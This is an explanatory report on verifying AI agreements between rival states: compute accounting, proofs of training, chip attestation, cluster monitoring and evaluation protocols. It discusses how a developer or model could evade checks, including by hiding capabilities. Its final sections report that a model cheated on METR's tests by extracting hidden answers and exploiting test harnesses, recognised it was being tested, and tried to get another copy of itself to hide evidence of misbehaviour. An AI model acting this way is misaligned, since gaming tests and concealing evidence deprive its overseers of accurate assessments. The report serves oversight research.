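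All the attackers in these experiments had suitable data, which may be the hardest part to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for preparing the WMDP datasets and exams, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. This gives some reassurance about a thief with a copy of the weights, but less about Developer B, which employs biologists and already has a large collection of suitable documents because it has just filtered them out of its training data.

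### Counting the computation

State A might therefore ask what else B's computers did. Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out what an inspector would have to establish in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their framework deals with large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and it has four subgoals:

- **1.A:** The developer describes its declared work accurately. If it says that it trained a certain model on certain data, it did.
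- **1.B:** The declared work complies with the rules. A developer might honestly declare a dataset that contains prohibited biological sequences.
- **2.A:** The declared computers did no other large-scale work.
- **2.B:** There are no undeclared computers capable of large-scale work.

If all four hold, every large-scale use of computing power complied with the rules. Assuming that B's records are true settles 1.A. The filtering experiments bear on 1.B, because they help to decide which data rules are worth having. Subgoal 2.B requires inspectors to keep track of chips from the factory onwards. Compute accounting serves 2.A, and it takes five steps:

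1. Inspectors count the chips at each declared site and make sure that none leave.
2. They multiply the number of chips by the maximum speed of each and by the length of the period. The result is the site's *peak capacity*, the most computation it could have done.
3. The developer declares what each chip was doing and when.
4. Inspectors check the declarations and subtract the chip time that they accept.
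5. They compare what remains with the amount of computation that a violation would need.

Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to counting other inputs because electricity has too many other uses and because algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

Suppose that the agreement bans any training run of more than 10^25 operations, and that Developer B has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. A period of 90 days has 7,776,000 seconds, so the peak capacity is

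10,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

If inspectors can account for 95% of the chip time, the chips could have performed up to 3.9 × 10^24 operations in the other 5%. That is below the limit, so B could not have completed a forbidden run in the unaccounted time. However, a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training later, so unaccounted time from several periods could together be enough for a forbidden run.

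| Time since counting began | Peak capacity | Unaccounted for at 95% | Unaccounted for at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 7.8 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| Two quarters | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Three quarters | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 9.3 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^24 |

After three quarters, the unaccounted-for 5% of chip time adds up to enough for a forbidden run. To rule out such a run over three years, inspectors would have to account for about 98.9% of the chip time. If B had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for nearly as large a share in the first quarter alone.

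These figures are cautious because they assume that chips run at maximum speed, which they rarely reach. Maiwald and colleagues assumed 34% of maximum speed in their cost estimates, and at that speed the hidden run would take eight quarters instead of three. But inspectors can't rely on the lower speed, since a violator might write more efficient software. They should also subtract chip time rather than operations. If B's chips spent the whole quarter on declared work at 34% of their maximum speed, an inspector who subtracted operations would wrongly find two thirds of the capacity unaccounted for.

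A violator has to defeat only one of the four subgoals, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Small violations can also combine. B could do half of a forbidden training run in the unaccounted-for 5% and the other half at a hidden site, and each half would look harmless. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each subgoal below the overall limit, for example at half of it.

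Compute accounting can thus give State A real confidence that B did not secretly train a very large model, but State A can't use it to find out whether B undid its own filter. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. B's 10,000 chips could do that in a little over a second at full speed. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take them about three minutes. No inspector could account for a data centre's time that closely. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but might not be able to verify a rule about all of it, because a small amount of computation is enough to break the stricter rule.

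### Why a small training run can produce a dangerous model

Governments have used training computation as a warning sign. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Both rules single out large models for closer examination, which is a reasonable use of a rough measure. But State A would be drawing a different inference if it concluded that a model below the threshold must be safe.

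Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6.3 × 10^24 in four years, so a developer could then produce it without exceeding a limit of 10^25.

In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. If Developer B uses 10^24 operations to train a small model on the answers of a model that took 10^26 to train, its record of the small training run is accurate but very misleading, because it omits the larger model's computation. An agreement could require developers to add that computation to the total, but B might not know the figure if another company made the larger model.

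B could also start with a model that someone else has trained and published. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models tended to be only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. B might then do only a brief fine-tuning run itself. Ansari cites work on two related methods, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

Finally, a model can do better if it uses more computation when it answers, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 with the extra computation. B could fit a training run of 10^24 operations into a single quarter's unaccounted time. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews covers computation at the time of use. The software around the model also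 affects how well it does, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

A ban on biological weapons faces a more basic difficulty because specialised models can be small from the start. By the same rule of thumb, Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10^21 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 10^25 limit. B's chips could train it in about ten minutes at full speed. Maiwald and colleagues warn that models of this general kind could help someone design new pathogens, and developers usually publish the weights. A limit high enough to allow ordinary research would miss such models.

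Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could go on preventing violations that need only a fixed amount of computation, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest concentrating on the newest and most powerful models, so that states can learn what those models do and prepare defences before models with the same abilities become easy to build. The alternative is to lower the limit as methods improve, which makes the accounting harder. With a limit of 10^24 operations, the 5% of computation that inspectors could not account for in Developer B's first quarter would be nearly four times the limit.

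## Can anyone check that the training records are true?

Developer B writes its own training records, and once State A has accused it, B has a strong incentive to write them in its own favour. Regulators have so far had to take such records largely on trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom provided no independent technical way to check the computation that developers report.

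Researchers have proposed several ways to check the records. State A could repeat parts of the training, rely on chips that sign reports about their own work, or ask B for a cryptographic proof. These methods differ mainly in what B has to reveal and whom State A has to trust.

### Re-running parts of the training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers routinely save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, along the way. In 2021 Jia and colleagues used these checkpoints in *proof of learning*, a method designed to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner can show the checkpoints and data that led to the final weights, and a thief should not be able to fake such a history with less computation than the training took.

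Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on a harder problem, which they call *proof of training data*. Developer B really did train its model, but it may want to lie about the data, and it may be willing to spend more computation on the lie than it spent on the training. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Before training, B commits to a random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
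2. During training, B saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
3. Afterwards, B gives the verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment.
5. For a few segments, the verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with B's next checkpoint.

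The two results never match exactly, because of small random variations in how the hardware computes. The verifier therefore divides the distance between the results by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is small enough. Re-running everything would be impractical. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

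The tests that need little computation rely on memorisation. A language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, then gradually forgets it. The verifier measures how much better each checkpoint predicts a declared document than documents the model never saw, and looks for a jump at the point in training where B says it used the document. Choi and colleagues found this jump in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. The verifier can also use the forgetting to help detect transcripts that B has assembled from different runs.

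The same test gives a rough limit on how much of the declared data B skipped. Suppose that 10% of unseen documents have a jump below some low cut-off, but only 2% of the documents that B declared for a segment do. Skipped documents should behave like unseen ones, so B can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. This calculation doesn't detect documents that B added without declaring them, which the verifier has to find by re-running the segment.

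The seed matters because the known ways of forging a transcript depend on choosing convenient starting weights, or on rearranging or inventing data to push the weights in a chosen direction. State B loses most of that freedom if it commits to the starting weights and the data order beforehand. It can't make that commitment after State A has accused it, so the agreement would have to require the commitment before any training begins.

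Choi and colleagues report that their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training. However, they call their methods heuristic and do not claim that the methods would withstand every future attack. They also accept that a check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

In Developer B's case, a few data points may be enough to matter. Suppose its transcript has 1,000 segments and State A re-runs 30 of them at random. If B lied about 100 segments, State A has about a 96% chance of re-running at least one of those. If B lied about only one, the chance is 3%. One segment could hold enough data to matter. In a 550-billion-token training run, the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, each segment would contain 550 million tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi undid the effect of a plain filter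 with only 100,000 tokens. State A could insist on always re-running the last few segments, since a model forgets what it learned earlier, but B could anticipate this.

This method also requires a lot of trust. The verifier receives B's training data and weights and has to keep them secret. If State A is the verifier, B must give a rival state its most valuable product, which may also be able to help make a weapon. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Yonadav Shavit, one of the inventors of proof of training data, to run the checks on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust, though they would first have to agree on one.

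### Signed reports from the chips

A chip that recorded its own work could spare B from showing its data to anyone. NVIDIA's H100, a chip made for AI, already contains a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the owner of the machine. It can produce a signed report, called an *attestation*:

1. NVIDIA builds secret keys into the chip during manufacture.
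2. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature.
3. The chip produces a signed report on its state.
4. A protected area on the computer's main processor verifies the report.

In principle, B could use such reports to back up its records without revealing the model. Both A and B would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone in its supply chain. A regulator in the manufacturer's own country may accept that, but a rival state may suspect that the manufacturer's government has a copy of the keys.

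Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on these chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, while large training runs use hundreds or thousands. NVIDIA had said it would add this support in a later generation. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around the protected environment in Intel's older processors.

The H100 also counts its operations, which could help check how much training B did, but NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. The more ambitious designs put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure next to the AI chip, where it would record all instructions and data and destroy its own secrets if someone broke in. Nobody has publicly shown a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to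 develop such mechanisms, and four more years to get enough of them into use.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale with four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Six of them bear on B's records:

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Records that the companies already keep for billing | Private data centres, and totals across companies | Currently deployable |
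| Visits by inspectors | The necessary technology | Continuous coverage | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates | Tests against operators who disguise their work | Currently deployable with cooperation, near-term without it |
| Signed reports on workloads | Reports from single chips | Coverage of whole clusters | Requires R&D |
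| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Counters for debugging | A working prototype | Requires R&D |
| Proof of learning and proof of training | Published methods | A protocol that is both efficient and provably secure | Requires R&D |

The mechanisms that are ready can show roughly how much computing B did and that B was probably training something. Mechanisms that could confirm what B trained, and on which data, still need research.

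### Monitoring the whole cluster

Rival states might never agree on a chip that both can trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, recalls that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He proposes leaving B's chips alone and monitoring the cables that connect them to the outside world:

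1. Guards and inspectors make sure that the chips can communicate with the outside only through certain cables.
2. Devices on those cables, called *network taps*, compute hashes of everything that passes and send only the hashes to State A. B keeps the data.
3. State A later picks some of the hashes at random, and B loads the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
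4. Three groups of computers, one trusted by B, one by State A and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and compare their answers.
5. If they agree, a short verdict in a format fixed beforehand leaves the building.

Each side trusts only its own computers. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives B a copy of everything State A receives, so B can confirm that only hashes get out. Both sides still depend on guards, sensors and inspections to make sure there is no other way in or out.

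Taps are ordinary equipment. Cankaya mentions, for example, 60 devices that monitor trading at the German stock exchange. The version for rival states exists only as a design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that would hash all of a data centre's traffic and remove hidden signals from it. They expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but say the design still needs testing in practice.

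Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the gateway would let a lot of hidden data through. Slight differences in rounding make a model's answers hard to reproduce exactly, and B could hide messages in that variation. They calculate that 200,000 chips serving a model at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They hope that methods for repeating computations exactly will prevent most of this leakage.

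A gateway at the edge of the data centre makes it harder for B to get the results of secret training out, but doesn't directly stop B from training a secret model inside. This works best when the result is an entire model, but someone who wants help with a weapon might need only a few pages of text. Cankaya and colleagues recognise the risk that B could work secretly inside and send out very small messages, and they leave it to other forms of monitoring.

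A failed check would also be hard to interpret. Cankaya notes that a hash may not match because B cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software made a mistake. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, since a state that treated every failed check as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. B could keep its data and weights secret. State A would have to trust certain well-studied mathematical assumptions and the software that checks the proof, which it could write itself, but it would not need to trust B, a chip manufacturer or a guard.

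B begins with a *commitment*, a value that fixes its data or weights without revealing them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use a standard kind. For a single secret number m, the commitment is

C = m·g + r·h

where g and h are public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that B keeps secret. Because r is random, C is equally likely to be any point on the curve (strictly, in the group that g and h belong to), whatever m is. To pass off a different number as the one behind C, B would have to work out how g and h are related, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Without r, State A could guess m, compute the commitment and see whether it matched. Model weights often take only a limited range of values after rounding, so such guesses could succeed.

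A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and B follows the procedure, B can always convince State A.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, B has only a negligible chance of convincing State A, however it cheats.
- **Zero knowledge:** State A learns that the statement is true and nothing more about B's secrets.

Cryptographic completeness guarantees that an honest B can produce a proof. It is unrelated to a completeness claim, which is the claim that B has left nothing out of its records.

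State A can check such a proof far faster than it could repeat the computation. A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, so B's claims are largely about long sums. Liang and colleagues check them with *sumcheck*. Suppose B claims that a polynomial's values at all 2^n combinations of n zeros and ones add up to c. In each round, B sends a short polynomial in one variable, and State A checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. State A then picks a random number, and the short polynomial's value at that number becomes the new claim. After n rounds, State A has only one value left to check.

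If B's original claim was false, B must send a false polynomial in at least one round, and it escapes detection only if State A happens to pick a random number at which the false polynomial equals the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and State A chooses from about 2^255 numbers. A sum with a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so B's chance of getting away with a false claim is at most 30d/2^255, which is practically zero.

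### What a full proof of training proves, and what it costs

In a full proof of training, B proves the following statement:

*I know data D and weights W such that D matches the first commitment, W matches the second, and the declared training procedure, run on D with the declared settings, produces W.*

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. B and the verifier first agree on the network's structure, the number of steps, the learning rates and the method for updating the weights. The proof then shows that B followed these settings on the committed data, but it doesn't show what the data contain. Showing that would require either a further proof from B about D or an inspector who reads D in confidence and checks it against the commitment.

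The difficulty is the amount of computation required, because B must prove every calculation in every training step. Liang and colleagues collected figures for Kaizen, ZKAudit, Confidential-DPproof and a system by Garg and colleagues. They left out zkDL, so the last row gives zkDL's own figures.

| System | Test model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after about an hour for the commitment |
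| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image network | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network | 10.1 million | About 15 minutes per training step |
| zkDL | An eight-layer network | Over 10 million | Less than a second per training step |

At 15 minutes per step, Kaizen would need about 2.9 years to prove 100,000 steps one after another. zkDL would need less than 28 hours for the same number, partly because it can combine the proofs of different steps without following the training order. The comparison is loose because the two systems proved the training of different networks, but it shows that Kaizen's figure is not a fixed limit.

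All these models are tiny. A model with a trillion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as zkDL's test network. If the proving time grew in proportion, proving a single training step could take more than a day on the same hardware. Even that estimate is too low, because zkDL's test used only 64 small images per step, far less data than a large model uses.

B could save time by committing to every checkpoint and proving only the steps that State A picks at random. Proving 300 steps with Kaizen would take 75 hours. If all 300 proofs checked out, State A could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the steps were false. But this gives up the main advantage of a full proof, that B cannot hide even one false step.

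Rounding is another difficulty. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers, whose rounded sums depend slightly on the order of addition. Cankaya describes reproducing these rounding errors inside a proof as an open problem. Unless someone solves it, B must either settle for proving that it trained a close imitation of its model or train the model in a way that suits the proof.

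### A faster proof of something else

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues published zkLLMPoT, a system for zero-knowledge proofs of training for large language models. It appears to remove the problem of how much computation these proofs require. Producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying it takes less than half a second.

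The proof is this fast because it leaves out the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. After B commits to its finished weights, the auditor chooses the test texts, so B can't prepare the model for them. B runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed weights produced the score it reports. The proof covers a single pass through the model, so it takes the same time whether B trained for a day or a year.

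Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish *verifiable training*, which certifies that weights came from a declared procedure and dataset, from *verifiable testing*, which certifies a model's score on a declared test. By these definitions, zkLLMPoT is a system for verifiable testing. It supplies outcome evidence, and State A would learn nothing from it about which data B used. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the training process, and they write that nobody should read a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

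The times also need some caution because they are estimates for the covered operators only, meaning the main types of calculation in a language model. Liang and colleagues timed these separately on artificial numbers and added up the results according to each model's size, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. Their figures are for a text of 512 tokens and exclude the one-time commitment to the weights, which takes B another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models.

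If State A doubts that B reported its test scores honestly, B could still use such a proof to show that it did, without revealing the weights to anyone. But the proof would be just as valid if the model scored low on dangerous biology only because of poor elicitation.

### What a perfect proof would tell State A

If engineers overcame all these difficulties, B could present a flawless proof of training for its largest model. State A would then know that the declared computation took place and produced these weights. B could not have swapped the dataset afterwards or understated the computation in the declared run. If the training started from random weights and an inspector had read the committed data, State A would also know that the model had learned from those documents and nothing else. B would then have proved a completeness claim for this one set of weights, which ordinary records can't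 do.

State A would not know whether the model is safe, even with a perfect proof of how it was trained. Such a proof for Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models would have confirmed that the researchers left out viral proteins, but the models still learned something about those proteins.

State A also wouldn't know whether B had other models or had fine-tuned this one since, because the proof would cover only the weights B chose to show.

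State A could at least check whether the model B offers to the public is the one in the proof. Another system, zkLLM, can prove that a committed model produced a given answer. Cankaya cites a proving time of 803 seconds on one chip for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, so proving 300 randomly chosen answers would take that chip a little under three days. But State A can sample only the answers it knows about, and B could keep a second model for a few of its own staff. Compute accounting could rule this out only if the second model needed a large training run.

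## What does following a prescribed test procedure prove?

Even a perfect proof of how Developer B trained its model does not show what the model can do, so somebody has to test it. If the tests find no ability to help anyone make a biological weapon, B could claim that the model lacks this ability, or only that testers looked for it in a certain version of the model, by a certain procedure, and did not find it. B can fully document the second claim because it concerns a limited number of things that people did on known dates, whereas the first covers every way of using the model, including ways that nobody tried.

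*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes *competence* (having a capability) from *performance* (successfully showing it). B's test records document only its model's performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

An agreement could still require B to follow a test procedure and treat any departure from it as a breach. That works only if an outsider can tell whether B followed the procedure.

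### What a protocol has to fix

An *evaluation protocol* is a written procedure that fixes how testers examine a model, score it and report the results. It has to be detailed because, as Kaur points out, a model's score also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and how they sample prompts. If the protocol doesn't specify one of these, B can pick the option that suits it and still truthfully say that it followed the protocol.

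Social scientists met this problem when they could not reproduce many published results. Researchers had stopped collecting data once the numbers looked good, switched to a different outcome or reported only the experiments that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) finds that researchers can do the same in experiments on AI agents, and can also vary the model, the prompts and the sampling settings until they get the result they want. B can get the result it wants even more easily, because it wants its model to fail.

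*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives a checklist, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The checklist covers reports rather than the tests themselves, but a test protocol has to specify most of the same items beforehand.

| Item | What the protocol should fix | What B could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, and which safeguards are on | Submit a version that only refuses |
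| Access | Whether testers get a version without safeguards, see its reasoning and may fine-tune it | Give testers no more than the public gets |
| Elicitation | The minimum effort, in methods, expert time and computing power | Stop looking after the first low score |
| Tools | The harness, search tools and other software | Leave out a tool that users will have |
| Trials | The number of tasks and of attempts at each | Run too few to find a rare success |
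| Scoring | The graders, their instructions and the threshold | Mark borderline answers as failures |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends | Stop after a lucky stretch |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating and how to score it | Choose the treatment that gives the lower score |
| Reporting | A numbered record of every run, including abandoned ones | Report only the most favourable run |

A missing rule on reporting can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 1% success rate, and B runs a 299-trial test 20 times with fresh prompts but reports only the run with the fewest successes. The chance that B can report a run with no successes is about 64%.

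Testing for several forbidden abilities has a similar effect. If a model is at the 1% limit on ten of them, ten separate tests of 299 trials have about a 40% chance of wrongly clearing it on at least one. One of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's remedies is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of abilities. Each test may then wrongly clear the model only 0.5% of the time, which takes 528 clean trials instead of 299.

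Long tasks, such as making a weapon, need a further rule. Testers may save time by starting the model from prepared points partway through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a clean result then depends on how much progress an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a task has three steps, the model has a 10% chance of success at each, and every attempt ends at its first failure. An attacker who must start over each time has about a 2% chance of finishing within 20 attempts, while one who keeps the completed steps has about a 38% chance. The paper's guarantee also assumes that the model is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the test does not check.

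### Why the tester should choose the tasks last

If B knew the questions in advance, it could train its model to get exactly those questions wrong. The testers can prevent this by choosing the tasks only after B has fixed the model:

1. The testers prepare a large pool of tasks and publish a hash of it, so that they can't change the pool later.
2. B publishes a hash of the model's weights.
3. A random draw that neither side controls selects the tasks.
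4. The testers run the model on computers that B cannot alter, and number every run.
5. They report all the runs and any departure from the protocol.

If the model could originally do every task in the pool and the testers draw 299 of them, B would have to make the model fail about 99% of the pool to have even a 5% chance of a clean result. B would therefore have to remove nearly all the ability the pool measures or train the model to hide it. Testers can look for hidden ability by fine-tuning the weights.

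The testers also have to commit to their procedure in advance. Otherwise, State A could suspect that they were too lenient with State B, and B could suspect that they changed the threshold after seeing the answers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends registering the hypotheses, methods and decision rules before the run, and documenting any deviation. It also recommends checking the scoring code beforehand, which leaves fewer innocent reasons to change it afterwards.

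### What the European code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), from 2025, contains official rules on testing. Independent experts wrote it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, covers testing mainly in its third appendix. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the text.

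The chapter requires developers to give testers adequate access, including, as appropriate, access to the model's reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. Developers must also bring in qualified independent testers, unless they look for testers and fail to find any, or the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

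The chapter requires elicitation methods that are at least "state of the art" and that match what the relevant attackers could do. Testers must also use tools like those the model will have in real use. The report to the EU's AI Office must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks, an account of the scoring and elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the testing software broke down in 10% of the runs, five random samples would miss the problem about 59% of the time. The AI Office may ask for more samples.

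The appendix does not specify the number of trials, a stopping rule or a way to score cheating. It does not require testers to choose their tasks after the developer has fixed the weights, although the chapter's glossary mentions keeping test data out of training and using large enough samples as ways to show that a test is sound. The chapter requires a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation but does not say how large it should be.

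State A could check from a calendar whether the testers had their 20 days, but it would find it much harder to check whether their elicitation was state of the art, which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. The flexibility makes sense for a regulator that can question a company and use its judgement. Rival states would probably want more of the details in writing, because each would expect the other to interpret anything left unspecified in its own favour.

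### How a scoring rule can decide the result

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

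Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR scored the same runs in three ways:

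| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, which is METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

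Suppose an agreement banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours. OpenAI could follow the prescribed test procedure perfectly, and Sol's result would still depend on how the procedure treated cheating. Under METR's standard rule, Sol would pass comfortably, since even the upper end of the interval is 40 hours. If cheating counted as success, the same runs would put Sol far over the limit. If the cheating were left out, the best estimate would be under the limit, but the interval would extend to more than a hundred times the limit.

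Counting cheating as failure is a poor rule for showing that a model lacks an ability, because a model that cheated on every task would score zero whether or not it could have solved them. The rule is sensible when a developer wants credit for what its model can do, since a stolen answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Under a cautious protocol for Developer B's biology tests, the testers would close the loophole and run the task again, and would treat the result as missing if they couldn't. They would also keep the record of the cheating, since breaking into the testing software is evidence of hacking ability.

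METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the prescribed measurement did not establish it.

### Declaring the assumptions

If developers had to publish and justify their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart proposed in 2024, such choices would come to light before anyone relied on a result. Suppose that B declares three:

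- **Threats:** the tests cover every way in which someone could use the model to make a weapon.
- **Tasks:** a model that fails the multiple-choice biology exam could not help with the real work.
- **Elicitation:** nobody will get more out of the model than the testers did.

The reviewers may notice that B considered people who ask the model questions but not people who connect it to a specialised protein model. B can add tests for this, but it will never be certain that its list is complete, especially if the attackers are backed by a state.

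The assumption about tasks is harder to defend, because the reviewers already have a counterexample. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models failed such an exam but could still use research summaries given in the prompt. B would have to test its model with access to a search tool and the relevant papers.

B may be able to defend the assumption about elicitation for customers whose access is monitored, but not for someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief can do whatever the testers did and also wait for better elicitation methods.

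B would then have a narrower claim, perhaps that its model gives no substantial help to customers who lack a state's resources and use known methods, as long as B keeps the weights secure. This is more honest than "the model cannot do it", and State A could challenge each part of it. But if the agreement bans the capability itself, the narrower claim doesn't show that B complied. Under Barnett and Thiergart's strict rule for high-risk systems, B would have to stop development. They also call their list of assumptions incomplete, so B could justify every assumption on it and still be wrong.

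Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions behind predictions of what future models will be able to do. One is that simpler abilities, which serve as warnings, always appear before the dangerous ones. Another is that the gap in computing power between the two is wide enough for testers to notice the warning. They think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously. They are more hopeful about tracking everything that goes into a model's capabilities, as long as developers report it honestly. B's training records would help with that. METR relied partly on such a claim when it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It found no risk-relevant changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives, or the tools and options available to it.

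METR has also tried something close to declared assumptions. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that the public version omitted some details and the checklist's specific wording, but that the omissions did not affect the conclusions. Even so, outside experts could not review the full assumptions, and such review is an important part of Barnett and Thiergart's proposal.

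### When a model recognises the test

Choosing the tasks at random does not help if the model can detect that it is being tested. McCaslin and colleagues recall how Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests with software that detected laboratory test conditions and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only then. A regulator could have run the official procedure perfectly and learned little about the cars' emissions on the road.

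AI models can now do the first half of this. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

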